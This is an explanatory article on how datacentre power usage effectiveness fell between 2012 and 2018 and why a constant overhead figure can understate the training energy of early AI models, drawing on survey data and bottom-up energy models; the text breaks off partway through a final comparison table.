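# The fall in datacentre overhead from 2012 to 2018 and its effect on energy estimates for early AI models

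## What datacentre overhead is and how it is measured

A datacentre is a room or building that houses servers, storage and network equipment, along with the machinery that keeps them powered and cool. The overhead is the electricity that this machinery uses on top of what the computers use. Some sites use almost as much electricity for cooling and power conversion as for computing, while the most efficient use a tenth as much or less. The industry average fell during the 2010s. Researchers who estimate how much energy went into an early artificial-intelligence (AI) model therefore have to decide how much overhead to add, usually without knowing which datacentre the model ran in.

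In *How Green Can AI Be?*, Morand, Ligozat and Névéol (2024) estimated the environmental impact of training AI systems listed in a database of notable models kept by the research organisation Epoch AI. They set power usage effectiveness (PUE), the standard measure of overhead, at 1.1 for every system, which they describe as close to optimal. They noted that PUE fell significantly between 2012 and 2018, so a constant 1.1 gives too little overhead for models released before computing moved to "hyper-scaler clouds", the giant sites where companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out computing. If they are right, estimates of this kind understate the energy used to train early models and overstate the growth in training energy since then. Morand and colleagues returned to the trend in training impacts in *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025).

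The claim is that the average datacentre became more efficient and that the datacentres where people trained models followed the average. The first part could be true without the second. Morand and colleagues write of sites "used to train ML models", but the work they cite for the fall in overhead, by Masanet and colleagues (2020), covers datacentres in general.

Training a model means running it repeatedly over a large body of examples and adjusting its internal numbers slightly each time so that its outputs improve. This keeps processors, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), busy for hours to months, and they generally account for most of the electricity used. To estimate the energy used by the whole site, an estimator multiplies the number of processors by the hours they run, the power each one draws and the PUE, so a 10% error in PUE causes a 10% error in the estimate.

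### The ratio and its arithmetic

PUE is the total energy entering a datacentre divided by the energy that reaches its computing equipment, which the industry calls IT energy. Two other quantities follow from it:

- Overhead per unit of computing energy = PUE − 1
- Overhead as a share of the site's total energy = 1 − 1/PUE

At a PUE of 1.6, each kilowatt-hour (kWh) of computing needs another 0.6 kWh of overhead, which is 37.5% of the 1.6 kWh total. At a PUE of 1.1, the overhead is 0.1 kWh, or about 9% of the total. Writers express overhead as a percentage of either computing energy or total energy, and the two are easy to confuse because "60% overhead" and "37.5% overhead" can describe the same building. The choice of measure also affects how large an improvement sounds. Going from 1.6 to 1.1 removes five-sixths of the overhead but cuts the total energy for a given amount of computing by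 only 31%.

A PUE of 1.0 would mean no overhead, and no site reaches it because supporting the equipment always takes some energy. James Hamilton of Amazon Web Services argued in *PUE and Total Power Usage Efficiency (tPUE)* that an operator could get below 1.0 by selling waste heat, for example to warm greenhouses, but PUE as normally defined gives no credit for that heat. The Green Grid, the industry body that promoted PUE from 2007, created a separate measure for reused energy.

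### Where the overhead goes

Electricity reaches a large site at high voltage, and transformers step it down. It then passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a set of batteries and converters that keeps the site running during a power cut, and through distribution units that feed the racks. Each stage loses some energy as heat. Nearly all the electricity the servers use also becomes heat, and removing it takes chillers, pumps, cooling towers and fans. The Data Center Metrics Task Force's *Recommendations for Measuring and Reporting Overall Data Center Efficiency* (2011) also lists smaller uses of electricity: lighting, fire suppression, security systems, building controls, and any offices or bathrooms that serve only the datacentre.

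In a site that runs mechanical chillers for much of the year, cooling is usually the largest item. The balance can be very different in an efficient building. Brady, Kapur and colleagues (2013), in *A Case Study and Critical Assessment in Calculating Power Usage Effectiveness*, worked through the sums for Facebook's datacentre in Prineville, Oregon, which blows filtered outside air over the servers and cools or humidifies it with a water mist. They took a group of 90 servers rated at 450 watts each and assumed that the servers drew 60% of that all year, which comes to 212,868 kWh. To this they added 1,048 kWh for cooling and moving air and 15,854 kWh for electrical losses:

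(212,868 + 1,048 + 15,854) / 212,868 = 1.08

Cooling used half a per cent as much energy as computing, and electrical losses made up 94% of the overhead. The result matches the PUE that Facebook reported, but the match is weaker evidence than it seems. Facebook's published specifications did not give the power of the fans and mist pumps, so Brady and colleagues scaled a figure from another datacentre, in Bedford, England. They also left out plant-room lighting and generator heaters.

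### What PUE leaves out

PUE divides a site's total energy use by the energy its IT equipment uses, so it does not measure how efficiently that equipment uses electricity. Fans inside a server count as IT energy, and so do the losses in its power supply and voltage regulators. As a result, PUE can rise when a site's energy use falls. Suppose a site uses 100 kWh of IT energy, 10 of which drive small fans in the servers, plus 30 kWh of overhead. Its PUE is 1.30. The operator then replaces the small fans with large shared ones that do the same job with 4 kWh. The site's total falls from 130 to 124 kWh, but the shared fans count as overhead, so PUE rises to 124/90, or 1.38. Hamilton describes this effect, as do Brady and colleagues. Hamilton proposed a stricter ratio, tPUE, which counts all fans and power conversions as overhead, including those inside servers.

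Lighting normally counts as overhead, but the LED lamps at Prineville take their power through network cables, so an operator could count them as IT energy and report a slightly lower PUE.

Idle and obsolete machines make a bigger difference. *Beyond PUE* (Bashroush and Lawrence, 2020), a report for the datacentre advisory organisation Uptime Institute, used data from about 300 sites that an EU-funded project assessed. Servers more than five years old made up 40% of the machines and used 66% of the IT energy, but supplied 7% of the computing capacity. PUE does not measure this waste. In one modelled case, raising the load on three-year-old servers from 5% to 25% of capacity cut the energy for a fixed job by 62%, because far fewer machines could do the work. Lowering PUE from 2 to 1.5 saved 25%.

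The source of the electricity doesn't affect PUE either. Under the task force's rules, a datacentre that runs entirely on solar power has the same PUE as an identical one on grid power.

PUE is a multiplier for IT energy, which means everything the servers draw. Anyone who estimates training energy from the power of the processors alone has to add the memory, fans and power-supply losses separately, because PUE does not include them.

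### Why old and new figures may not match

The Green Grid introduced PUE in 2007 and defined it as total facility power divided by IT equipment power, according to the trade magazine Mission Critical. Power, in kilowatts, is the rate at which a site draws electricity at one moment, so an operator could measure it on a cold morning, when the site needed little cooling, and publish a low ratio. Mission Critical describes this as one of the loopholes in the original version. In 2011 The Green Grid switched to annual energy, in kilowatt-hours. In February of that year, an international task force also agreed to define PUE by energy (Energy Star, *Harmonizing Global Metrics for Data Center Energy Efficiency*, 2011).

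The change of definition did not end the use of snapshots. The Data Center Metrics Task Force "strongly" recommended twelve months of energy data in May 2011, but it kept an entry-level category for operators without energy meters, who could divide the site's peak power by the peak power of the computers. A snapshot makes a site look better than its yearly average if taken in winter and worse if taken in summer. The change is probably a modest problem for the period that Morand and colleagues discuss, 2012 to 2018, because it came just before the period began. It matters more for comparisons that go back to 2007.

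A larger difficulty is that PUE depends on where the operator puts the meters. The task force allowed operators to measure IT energy at the output of the UPS, at the output of the distribution units, or where each machine plugs in. If a site draws 1,500 kWh and its UPS delivers 1,000 kWh, a meter at the UPS gives a PUE of 1.50. If the equipment between the UPS and the servers uses 40 kWh of that, meters at the plugs give 1,500/960, or 1.56. As operators improved their metering by measuring closer to the servers, their reported PUE could rise with no change in efficiency.

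The total is open to interpretation too. Hamilton noted that large facilities often take their supply at medium or high voltage and bear the transformer losses themselves, while many small ones take it at low voltage, after the losses have occurred in someone else's transformer. This makes small sites look somewhat more efficient than they are. He also described suppliers of container datacentres who counted the whole container, including its air conditioning, as IT equipment. Google's reported fleet average of 1.10 would be as low as 1.06 with narrower boundaries, according to Google's *Helping businesses save energy in the cloud*.

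PUE also depends on how full the site is, because chillers, pumps and UPS units use a good deal of energy even at light load. If a hall's support equipment drew a constant 300 kilowatts, its PUE would be 1.6 when the computers drew 500 kilowatts and 1.3 when they drew 1,000. At real sites part of the overhead shrinks with the load, but Bashroush and Lawrence still expect PUE to rise significantly when IT energy drops. Brady and colleagues add that an operating site normally achieves its design PUE, the figure its builders advertise, only at full load. Average PUE can therefore fall because new halls filled up, even if the cooling equipment did not improve. It can also rise for a good reason, as when an organisation replaces old servers with fewer, more efficient ones and leaves the cooling plant unchanged.

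The size of this effect depends on the cooling system. On the Prineville figures, cooling would still be only about 1.5% of IT energy if the servers drew 20% of their rated power instead of 60% and the fans and pumps ran as before. An older site with large chillers has much more fixed overhead, so the same drop in server load would increase its overhead more, relative to IT energy.

Climate also complicates comparisons. *Is PUE Dead?* (2025), by Equinix, a company that rents out datacentre space, gives the example of two sites with PUEs of 1.45 and 1.35. The second looks more efficient, but its PUE may be lower because the local climate is cooler.

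### Kinds of site

The server room or closet, at the small end, is a space in an ordinary building where a department or laboratory keeps its own machines. *Matryoshka Dolls and Data Centers* (2009), a blog post on datacentre design, gives the example of a converted janitor's closet with two household fans, and says its owner should not expect a good PUE.

An in-house site is one that an organisation runs for its own use. The smallest are server closets. Writers also call these sites traditional, internal, enterprise or on-premises. A colocation site rents out space, power and cooling to customers who bring their own equipment, so the landlord controls the overhead and the tenants control the servers. A hyperscale site is a warehouse-size datacentre that a company such as Google, Amazon, Microsoft or Meta runs for its own services, for cloud customers, or for both.

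Bashroush and Lawrence assigned a range of PUEs to each environment when they modelled the energy cost of a fixed job. These are their examples of likely conditions, not survey results:

| Environment | Best practice | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Colocation | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Public cloud | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

The 1.1 that Morand and colleagues applied to every model is the best-practice figure for a public cloud. The ranges for different kinds of site overlap, and a well-run in-house site has as low an overhead as an average cloud one, so knowing the kind of site narrows the estimate but doesn't determine the exact figure.

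Server closets may have no PUE. The task force wrote its rules for datacentres with their own power and cooling systems, including those that occupy one floor of a larger building. The rules don't cover a server room that shares an office block's air conditioning, because nobody can meter its share of the cooling. If a research group trained an early model on a few GPUs in such a room, there was still overhead, but any figure for it today is an estimate.

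## What operator surveys show about the average site

Nobody meters datacentres across the whole industry, so evidence about the average site comes mostly from operators who report their own PUE. Uptime Institute, the advisory organisation behind *Beyond PUE*, has the longest series. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) puts the average at 1.52, down from 2.50 in 2007. About 87% of that fall had happened by 2013 or 2014, when the average reached 1.65. Morand and colleagues wrote that PUE fell significantly between 2012 and 2018. Uptime's figures show that the average site improved over those years, but mostly at the very start.

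### Uptime's averages from 2007 to 2026

Different values have been published for several of the early years. The table lists the series from Uptime's 2026 chart, with other values that Uptime or the trade press gave for the same years.

| Year | Uptime's 2026 chart | Other published values |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 2.50 | 2.1 |
| 2011 | 1.98 | 1.8, 1.89 |
| 2012 | – | 1.8, 1.8 to 1.89 |
| 2013 | – | 1.65, 1.67 |
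| 2014 | 1.65 | 1.7 |
| 2018 | 1.58 | |
| 2019 | 1.67 | |
| 2020 | 1.59 | 1.58 |
| 2021 | 1.57 | |
| 2022 | 1.55 | |
| 2023 | 1.58 | |
| 2024 | 1.56 | |
| 2025 | 1.54 | |
| 2026 | 1.52 | |

Uptime Institute (2018) took the 2007 figure from a survey of its Network, a user group for owners and operators of large datacentres, and the 2011 figure from its first survey of the wider industry. Some of the drop from 2.50 to 1.98 may therefore reflect a change in who answered. *Trends in data centre energy consumption under the European Code of Conduct* (Bertoldi, Avgerinou and Castellazzi, 2017) quotes a 2013 Uptime survey that put 2007 at 2.1 and 2011 at 1.89, which makes the early fall less than half as large.

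Sources disagree most about the 2011 value. Miller's news report from the opening of Uptime's annual conference, *Uptime Institute* (2011), gave 1.8, from more than 500 datacentres. Data Center Knowledge, a trade site, gave 1.89 when it covered the 2014 survey, and Uptime's reports since 2018 give 1.98. None of them explains the difference. *Uptime Institute reveals IT's energy cost blindness* (Hernandez, 2011) reported the conference result as a range, 1.6 to 1.99. The midpoint is about 1.8, so respondents may have picked from bands, and Uptime may later have calculated the average another way. Alternatively, someone may have swapped the last two digits of 1.89 or 1.98. Both explanations are guesses. A comparison that starts in 2011 shows a fall to 1.65 of between 0.15 and 0.33, depending on the value used.

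For 2012, Mission Critical (2012) reported an average PUE of 1.8 to 1.89, and Data Center Knowledge later gave 1.8. Uptime's 2018 report assigns the 1.65 average to the 2013 survey, but its charts since 2022 place it at 2014. Data Center Knowledge gives 1.67 for 2013 and 1.7 for 2014. The average was probably between 1.65 and 1.7 in those two years.

The average fell from 1.65 in 2013 to 1.58 in 2018, then rose to 1.67 in 2019. Lawrence, Ascierto and Heslin (2019), in *Uptime Institute global data center survey 2019*, speculated that the rise might be due to extreme heat during 2019 and to emptier halls as companies moved work to the public cloud. Heat is a weak explanation because Uptime ran the survey in March and April, before the northern summer. A different mix of respondents seems at least as likely, since the average was back to 1.58 in the early results that Lawrence (2020) published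 in April 2020, in *Data center PUEs flat since 2013*, and was 1.59 in the full report that July. The 2019 rise of 0.09 was larger than the whole fall from 2013 to 2018, so that fall could also be partly noise.

### Why the fall stopped

Uptime attributes the early gains to cheap changes. Operators put barriers between the cold air entering the servers and the hot air leaving them, raised the supply air temperature, and tuned their fans and cooling controls. By 2014 most of the easy savings were gone. Matt Stansberry, Uptime's content director, said "We're not really getting anywhere" at that year's conference.

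New datacentres kept getting more efficient. Ascierto and Lawrence (2020), in *Uptime Institute global data center survey 2020*, put the PUE of most new sites at 1.2 to 1.4, but added that operators could not economically or safely bring thousands of older sites to that level. Bizo, Ascierto and colleagues (2021), in *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2021*, gave the same explanation for that year's average of 1.57. Old sites also close slowly, and in 2026, 27% of Uptime's respondents worked in a datacentre more than 15 years old.

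### How the survey's design affects the average

Uptime asked operators for the annual PUE of their largest datacentre in surveys from at least 2012 to 2024. Large sites usually have lower overhead, so the survey average is lower than the average for all the sites these organisations run. The sites reported in 2020 ranged from 1 megawatt (MW) to more than 60 MW, which leaves out server rooms and closets. A typical small in-house server room in 2012 probably had a PUE above the average of about 1.8 that Uptime reported.

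The survey question has since changed from asking about "the largest data center" an organisation had (Uptime Institute, 2024) to asking about "your data center" (Uptime Institute, 2025). Dietrich and Donnellan (2025), in *Mapping PUE trends by data center region, age and size*, still describe the question as being about the largest site, although their own chart uses the new wording. In 2026 the average PUE was 1.45 for respondents' largest sites and 1.52 for the sites they work in. If the earlier averages do refer to largest sites, the comparable fall since 2024 is from 1.56 to 1.45, nearly three times the fall in the headline series. This does not affect the figures for 2012 to 2018, but it makes it less certain that the plateau has continued to the present.

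Each respondent counts once, whatever the size of the site, so a 1 MW hall affects the average as much as a 60 MW one. A respondent whose company has thirty efficient sites reports on only one of them. The average therefore mostly reflects the many older, smaller buildings and is a poor guide to the sites where most computing happens. Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2025), in *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2025*, call the headline figure a "weighted average", which is confusing because the weights are per respondent and don't depend on size.

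The mix of respondents also changes from year to year. In 2018 about 30% worked for service providers such as colocation and cloud companies, and 62% were in the US, Canada or Europe. By 2026 those shares had fallen to nearly a quarter and 52%. Uptime Institute's *Data Center Capacity Growth Trends* (2026) reports that sites with at least 30 MW of computing capacity rose from 12% of the sample in 2023 to 24% in 2026. Changes in the sample can shift survey results even if the sites stay the same. For example, the share of operators who track water use dropped from 51% to 39% in a single year, and Davis, Bizo and colleagues (2022), in *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2022*, thought a larger and more diverse sample might be the cause.

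In 2011, 18% of respondents did not know their PUE. Operators who don't measure overhead probably don't run the most efficient sites, so leaving them out is likely to make the average look better than it is.

Survey averages can depend heavily on who responds. TechCentral.ie's *Data centre energy efficiency* (2013) reported that Digital Realty Trust, a datacentre landlord, had surveyed 300 IT decision-makers at large North American companies and found an average PUE of 2.9. Uptime's latest figure at the time, from a survey of 1,100 datacentre users, was 1.8 to 1.89. The Digital Realty respondents may have known less about their buildings, since, as Bizo and colleagues note, a property department often pays the electricity bill at privately owned sites. Uptime's figure is more plausible, but it is also self-reported.

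### Differences by region, age and size

Dietrich and Donnellan broke down the 2025 results for 519 sites, about 5% of the datacentres listed worldwide in a commercial directory. Roughly half had a PUE below 1.5, and 26% were above 1.7.

Results varied widely by region. In China 78% of sites were below 1.5, compared with a little over half in Europe, North America and the rest of Asia-Pacific, and 27% in Latin America and in the Middle East and Africa. Dietrich and Donnellan attribute the high values to hot climates, less sophisticated cooling and a shortage of skilled staff.

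Larger and newer sites also tended to have lower overhead. Among sites drawing less than 1 MW, 37% had a PUE below 1.5, compared with 67% of those drawing more than 20 MW. A third of sites more than 20 years old were below 1.5, compared with two-thirds of North American and European sites no more than ten years old.

Some of the finer categories contain very few sites. Among Chinese datacentres 11 to 20 years old, 57% had a PUE below 1.3, a higher share than among newer Chinese sites. The small sample could explain this odd result. Uptime had only about 50 Chinese respondents, roughly 70% of them with newer sites, and the published percentages for the older group, 57% and 71%, would fit a group of just seven.

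### European data from the Code of Conduct

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre collects separate figures through its EU Code of Conduct for Data Centres, a voluntary programme that began in 2008. Operators who join submit energy readings and commit to a list of good practices. By the end of 2016, 325 datacentres had applied. Bertoldi and colleagues found a mean PUE of 1.80 across the 289 that had approval and complete energy data.

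| Year of approval | Mean PUE | Sites approved |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 1.86 | 33 |
| 2010 | 1.96 | 19 |
| 2011 | 1.73 | 58 |
| 2012 | 1.90 | 41 |
| 2013 | 1.78 | 54 |
| 2014 | 1.86 | 27 |
| 2015 | 1.72 | 24 |
| 2016 | 1.64 | 30 |

The average in Bertoldi and colleagues' table rises in 2010, 2012 and 2014, although they describe it as "declining year after year". Each row covers a new group of applicants, so the table does not follow any site over time. Pooling several years gives a steadier estimate. The 151 sites from 2009 to 2012 average 1.83 and the 135 from 2013 to 2016 average 1.75, a decline of 0.08 over about four years. Comparisons between single years depend heavily on the starting year, since the fall to 2016 is 0.26 from 2012 but 0.09 from 2011.

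The readings are rough. Applicants had to enter only one month of metering data, and Bertoldi and colleagues extrapolated from entries that covered less than a year. Seasonal variation can therefore distort the results, as it does with snapshots. They dropped 21 sites with impossible, extreme or inconsistent entries before plotting the distribution. Of the 268 that remained, only four had a PUE between 1.0 and 1.2. The PUE of 1.1 that Morand and colleagues applied to every model would have been exceptional even among these sites, which had volunteered for an efficiency programme.

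PUE also varied with climate, averaging 1.71 in the Nordic countries and 2.00 in southern Europe. It varied little with floor area, as the averages for all sizes were between 1.76 and 1.84, and Bertoldi and colleagues concluded that IT capacity had no effect on efficiency. The newest buildings, from 2010 to 2015, averaged 1.88, worse than the 1.74 for those from 2005 to 2010. This might be because the new halls were partly empty, but the data are not enough to confirm it.

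PUE was only weakly linked to site size, so weighting sites by energy use changes the average little. The average site in the programme used 13,684 megawatt-hours a year in total and 7,871 for computing. If both means cover the same sites, the energy-weighted PUE was about 1.74, close to the site average of 1.80.

### Whether overhead fell sharply between 2012 and 2018

On Uptime's figures, the average site's PUE fell from between 1.8 and 1.89 in 2012 to 1.58 in 2018. Overhead per unit of computing energy fell by 28% to 35%, and the total energy for a given amount of computing fell by 12% to 16%. The decline can fairly be called significant, but it was sharp only at the beginning, because between three-fifths and three-quarters of the drop in PUE came in the year to 2013. From 2013 to 2018, total energy per unit of computing fell by only about 5%.

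The European series, unlike Uptime's, has no clear break around 2013, and its lowest value is in 2016. With 19 to 58 new sites a year, it is too noisy to disprove the plateau in Uptime's data, but it suggests that the timing of changes in PUE varied between groups of operators. In both sources, a typical surveyed site still had a PUE well above 1.5 at the end of the period.

### How a flat site average can hide a falling energy-weighted one

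Suppose an industry has nine small sites with a PUE of 1.7, each using 1 unit of IT energy, and one large site with a PUE of 1.2 that uses 3 units. The site average is 1.65. The energy-weighted average, in which each site counts in proportion to its IT energy, is about 1.58:

(9 × 1.7 + 3 × 1.2) / 12 = 1.575

The large site then grows to 27 units and nothing else changes. The site average is still 1.65, but the energy-weighted average drops to about 1.33:

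(9 × 1.7 + 27 × 1.2) / 36 = 1.325

No building has become more efficient. The two averages can even move in opposite directions. If the small sites lose a fifth of their load to the large one, their cooling plant runs less efficiently and their PUE might rise to 1.75. The site average then rises to 1.70 while the energy-weighted average falls to 1.31. Lawrence and colleagues gave this kind of loss of load as a possible explanation for the 2019 rise. A year later, Ascierto and Lawrence wrote that overall efficiency had improved despite the flat average, because more of the computing was being done in big, efficient facilities.

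Uptime has since measured the gap between the site average and an average weighted by IT capacity. Davis (2024), in *Large data centers are mostly more efficient, analysis confirms*, found a weighted average PUE of 1.47 in the 2023 survey, against 1.58 when every site counts equally. Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) gives 1.36 against 1.52. The weighted figure therefore fell by 0.11 over three years and the site average by 0.06, though the 2026 sample had more very big sites, which may explain some of the difference. Weighting by capacity also only approximates weighting by energy, since a half-empty hall counts as if it were full. Uptime expanded its questionnaire in 2023 to make this analysis possible, so it has no weighted figures for the 2010s, and energy-weighted averages for that decade have to come from models of the whole industry.

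## How computing moved to hyperscale sites and lowered the average

Two studies estimated the energy-weighted average PUE for the 2010s from counts of the industry's equipment. Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues (2020) modelled the world from 2010 to 2018 in *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates*, which Morand and colleagues cite for the fall in overhead. Shehabi, Smith and colleagues (2018) used a similar model for the US in *Data center growth in the United States*. They published the PUE they assigned to each kind of site, so the effect of sites becoming more efficient can be separated from the effect of computing moving to more efficient kinds of site.

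Average PUE fell by 25% in the global model. In the US model, it fell by 21% between 2010 and 2020, and about half of that fall, or somewhat more, came from the changing mix of datacentres.

### How a bottom-up model works

A bottom-up model adds up the electricity used by individual pieces of equipment. The researchers start with sales figures, mostly from the market-research firm International Data Corporation (IDC), and estimate how many servers, storage drives and network ports are running in each kind of site. Multiplying each count by the equipment's average power and the hours in a year gives the IT energy. They then add the overhead:

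Infrastructure energy = (server energy + storage energy + network energy) × (PUE − 1)

Shehabi and colleagues (2018) distinguished eleven kinds of site by size, from closets to hyperscale, and by whether an organisation ran the site for itself or as a service provider, such as a colocation company.

A server's power depends on its utilisation, the share of its computing capacity in use:

Server power = idle power + utilisation × (maximum power − idle power)

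They put the power draw of a typical two-processor server in 2010 at 216 watts when idle and 365 watts at full load. The table applies their 2010 inputs to the same server in two places.

| | In-house server room | Hyperscale site |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | 10% | 40% |
| Server power | 231 W | 276 W |
| PUE | 2.60 | 1.25 |
| Overhead | 369 W | 69 W |
| Total power | 600 W | 345 W |
| Total power ÷ utilisation | 6,000 W | 860 W |

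The last row shows the power needed to do the work of one fully used server, which is about seven times higher in the server room. Shehabi and colleagues found a gap of nearly that size in 2010 between small in-house sites and large service-provider ones.

The difference in PUE contributes a factor of 2.1 (2.60/1.25) to this gap, and busier servers contribute the other factor of 3.3. Moving ordinary office or web software to a hyperscale site therefore saved more energy by keeping servers busier than by cutting overhead. But an AI training run keeps its processors busy wherever it takes place, so moving one from a server room to a hyperscale site would have gained most of the factor of 2.1 and little of the 3.3.

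### The shift effect in the US model

These are the PUE values that Shehabi and colleagues assigned to each size of site:

| Size of site | 2010 | 2020 (projected) |
|---|---|---|
| Closet | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Room | 2.60 | 2.35 |
| Localized | 2.08 | 1.88 |
| Mid-tier | 1.98 | 1.79 |
| High-end | 1.77 | 1.60 |
| Hyperscale | 1.25 | 1.13 |
| Weighted average | 1.9 | 1.51 |

Every size of site except closets improves by 9.6%, which is what a cut of 1% a year gives over ten years (0.99¹⁰ = 0.904). It reproduces all five of the 2020 values to two decimal places. The improvements therefore look like one assumed rate applied to each of those sizes, rather than separate measurements. The closet figure is probably also a rough guess, since it is lower than the figure for rooms and never changes.

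The average falls by 21%, more than twice as much as any single row. If the mix of sites had stayed as it was in 2010, the average would have fallen only to about 1.72:

1.9 × 0.904 = 1.72

Improvement within each kind of site therefore accounts for 0.18 of the total fall of 0.39. The other 0.21, or 54%, comes from computing moving to more efficient kinds of site (the shift effect).

The split depends slightly on the order of the steps. Changing the mix first, with PUEs still at their 2010 values, gives 1.51/0.904 = 1.67, so the shift effect is 0.23, or 59% of the fall. Rounding has a similar influence because Shehabi and colleagues gave the 2010 average to one decimal place. A true value of 1.85 or 1.95 would change the 54% to 48% or 58%. The inputs are only precise enough to put the shift's share at about half or somewhat more.

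If all sites below hyperscale are treated as one group, the averages also imply that hyperscale sites needed between 35% and 42% of US IT energy in 2020 to bring the average down to 1.51, depending on whether they started with none of it in 2010 or with 10%. That agrees with an earlier version of the model, which Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Berkeley Lab), a US government laboratory, published in 2016. That version put 24% of US servers in hyperscale sites in 2014 and 40% by 2020.

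Those server counts are the weakest part of the calculation. Nobody had a census of servers by kind of site, so Shehabi and colleagues assumed that every "unbranded" server (one that a manufacturer builds to a customer's specification and sells directly) was in a hyperscale site.

Berkeley Lab later obtained analysts' estimates of the number of racks in each kind of building. *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024) used them to lower the estimated hyperscale share of servers to 8% in 2014 and 25% in 2020. If 25% is right and the PUE inputs are unchanged, the 2020 average is about 1.6 and the shift to hyperscale sites explains roughly two-fifths of the fall. The new data also showed colocation growing faster than previously estimated, with hyperscale and colocation sites together going from 20% of servers in 2014 to 57% in 2020. The revision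 therefore seems to affect which kind of site the computing moved to more than whether it moved.

### What happens when efficiency stays fixed

Shehabi and colleagues also projected US datacentre electricity use in 2020 under three scenarios with the same demand for computing. They projected about 73 terawatt-hours (TWh; one TWh is a billion kWh) if current trends continued, 45 TWh if every operator adopted the best existing practices, and nearly 170 TWh if operating practices stayed as they were in 2010 (the "frozen efficiency" scenario).

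Overhead explains only part of the gap between 73 and 170. Dividing 73 TWh by the average PUE of 1.51 gives 48 TWh of IT energy. If only the PUE had stayed at its 2010 value, the total would have been:

48.3 × 1.9 = 92 TWh

Keeping the old overhead therefore raises the projection by 19 TWh, or 26%. The remaining 78 TWh comes from the IT equipment. If average utilisation had stayed at 14% instead of rising to 28%, the country would have needed 35.4 million servers instead of 18.3 million, and each would have wasted more power when idle.

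The 19 TWh can be split again. If the PUE of each kind of site had stayed fixed while the mix changed, the average would have been 1.67 and the total 81 TWh. Fixing the mix as well adds the remaining 11 of the 19 TWh. A forecaster who knew that individual sites improved by only 1% a year but ignored the move between kinds of site would have missed more than half of the effect.

Assuming that overhead stayed constant causes the opposite error for earlier years. Applying the 2020 average overhead to computing done in 2010 understates its total energy by about a fifth.

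### The global fall from 2010 to 2018

Masanet and colleagues applied the same approach to the whole world. Koomey (2020), in *Our article on changes in data center electricity use*, a summary by one of the co-authors, lists the main results for 2010 to 2018:

- PUE fell by 25%.
- Electricity use rose by 6%, from 194 to 205 TWh, or about 1% of the world's electricity.
- The number of compute instances rose to 6.5 times its 2010 level.
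- The number of physical servers rose by 30%.

A compute instance is roughly one virtual machine, a software copy of a computer that shares a physical server with others. Energy per instance fell to 1.057/6.5, or 16%, of its 2010 level. The paper became well known for this drop of about 20% a year.

Most of the drop had nothing to do with cooling or power conversion. Energy per instance is the product of three quantities, each given here as a ratio of its 2018 value to its 2010 value:

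| Quantity | Ratio, 2018 to 2010 |
|---|---|
| PUE | 0.75 |
| IT energy per physical server | 1.08 |
| Physical servers per instance | 0.20 |
| Energy per instance | 0.163 |

If total electricity use rose by 5.7% while PUE fell by a quarter, IT energy, which includes storage and network equipment, rose by 41%. The number of servers grew by 30%, so IT energy per server rose by 8%.

Because the ratios multiply, logarithms are the natural way to divide the fall among them. PUE accounts for ln(0.75)/ln(0.163), or about 16%, of the fall. Running more instances on each server accounts for almost nine-tenths. Together these exceed 100% because energy per server rose slightly, which offset part of the savings. Koomey also lists a fourfold drop in "server energy intensity". That can't be a further factor here, because the three in the table already explain the whole fall. It probably refers to energy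 per calculation, and software has used up much of that gain by doing more calculations.

The flat trend in global datacentre electricity use is therefore poor evidence about overhead. The modelled average PUE fell by only a quarter, which is equivalent to a drop from 2.0 to 1.5, while energy per instance fell by 84%. Mistaking the 84% for a fall in overhead would suggest that early AI models had several times the overhead of recent ones.

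The dates also differ, since the 25% fall is measured from 2010 and Morand and colleagues wrote of a fall between 2012 and 2018. If energy-weighted PUE fell at a steady rate, it dropped by about 19% from 2012 to 2018. Uptime's site average fell by 12% to 16% over the same six years, so the energy-weighted decline was probably somewhat larger. However, the steady rate is a guess, and Uptime's figures suggest that progress was quicker in the early years.

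### Growth at large sites and decline at small ones

In *How much energy do data centers really use* (2020), Masanet and Lei, who both worked on the global model, attributed the near-plateau in electricity use to more efficient equipment, software that lets several applications share a server, and the migration of most compute instances to large cloud and hyperscale sites with very efficient cooling.

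The word "migration" suggests that companies closed their server rooms and moved the contents. Some did, but new computing at large sites seems to explain much more of the change. Linux Adictos (2020), a technology news site that covered the study, reported that traditional datacentres hosted 79% of the world's compute instances in 2010 and that cloud datacentres hosted 89% in 2018. Combining these shares with the 6.5-fold growth gives:

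| Compute instances (2010 total = 100) | 2010 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional sites | 79 | 72 |
| Cloud sites | 21 | 579 |

The number of computing instances fell by about a tenth at traditional sites and grew about 27-fold at cloud sites, according to Linux Adictos, a secondary source. Traditional sites use more electricity per instance, so their share of IT energy in 2018 was higher than their 11% share of instances.

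US server energy use also shifted away from in-house datacentres, which accounted for more than 60% of it in 2014 and nearly 10% in 2023, according to the 2024 Berkeley Lab report. Total server energy rose from about 30 TWh to nearly 100 TWh over the same period. In-house use therefore fell from roughly 18 TWh to 10 TWh, while use everywhere else rose from about 12 TWh to about 90 TWh. *Sources of data center energy estimates*, a review by Mytton and Ashtine, cites a fall in the number of datacentres worldwide from about 8.6 million in 2015 to 7.2 million in 2021, while operators were rapidly opening hyperscale sites.

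In 2018, people who still ran software in a server room therefore had roughly the same overhead as before, and we can infer little about it from the fall in the industry average.

Dale Sartor, a Berkeley Lab engineer, gave the move to hyperscale sites even more credit than Masanet and Lei did. Berkeley Lab's *Data Centers Successful in Energy Efficiency Measures* quotes him as saying that the decade's gains were "mostly thanks to market shifts to big data center operators". This is compatible with PUE explaining only one-sixth of the fall in energy per instance, because large operators also use more of their servers' capacity.

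### Berkeley Lab's later estimates

Berkeley Lab has since revised its US figures twice, first in 2024 and again in June 2026, in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026). The table compares the average PUEs in the three publications. Asterisks mark PUEs interpolated linearly between the 2010 and 2020 values.

| Year | Shehabi and colleagues (2018) | Shehabi and colleagues (2024) | Smith and colleagues |
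|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 1.9 | – | – |
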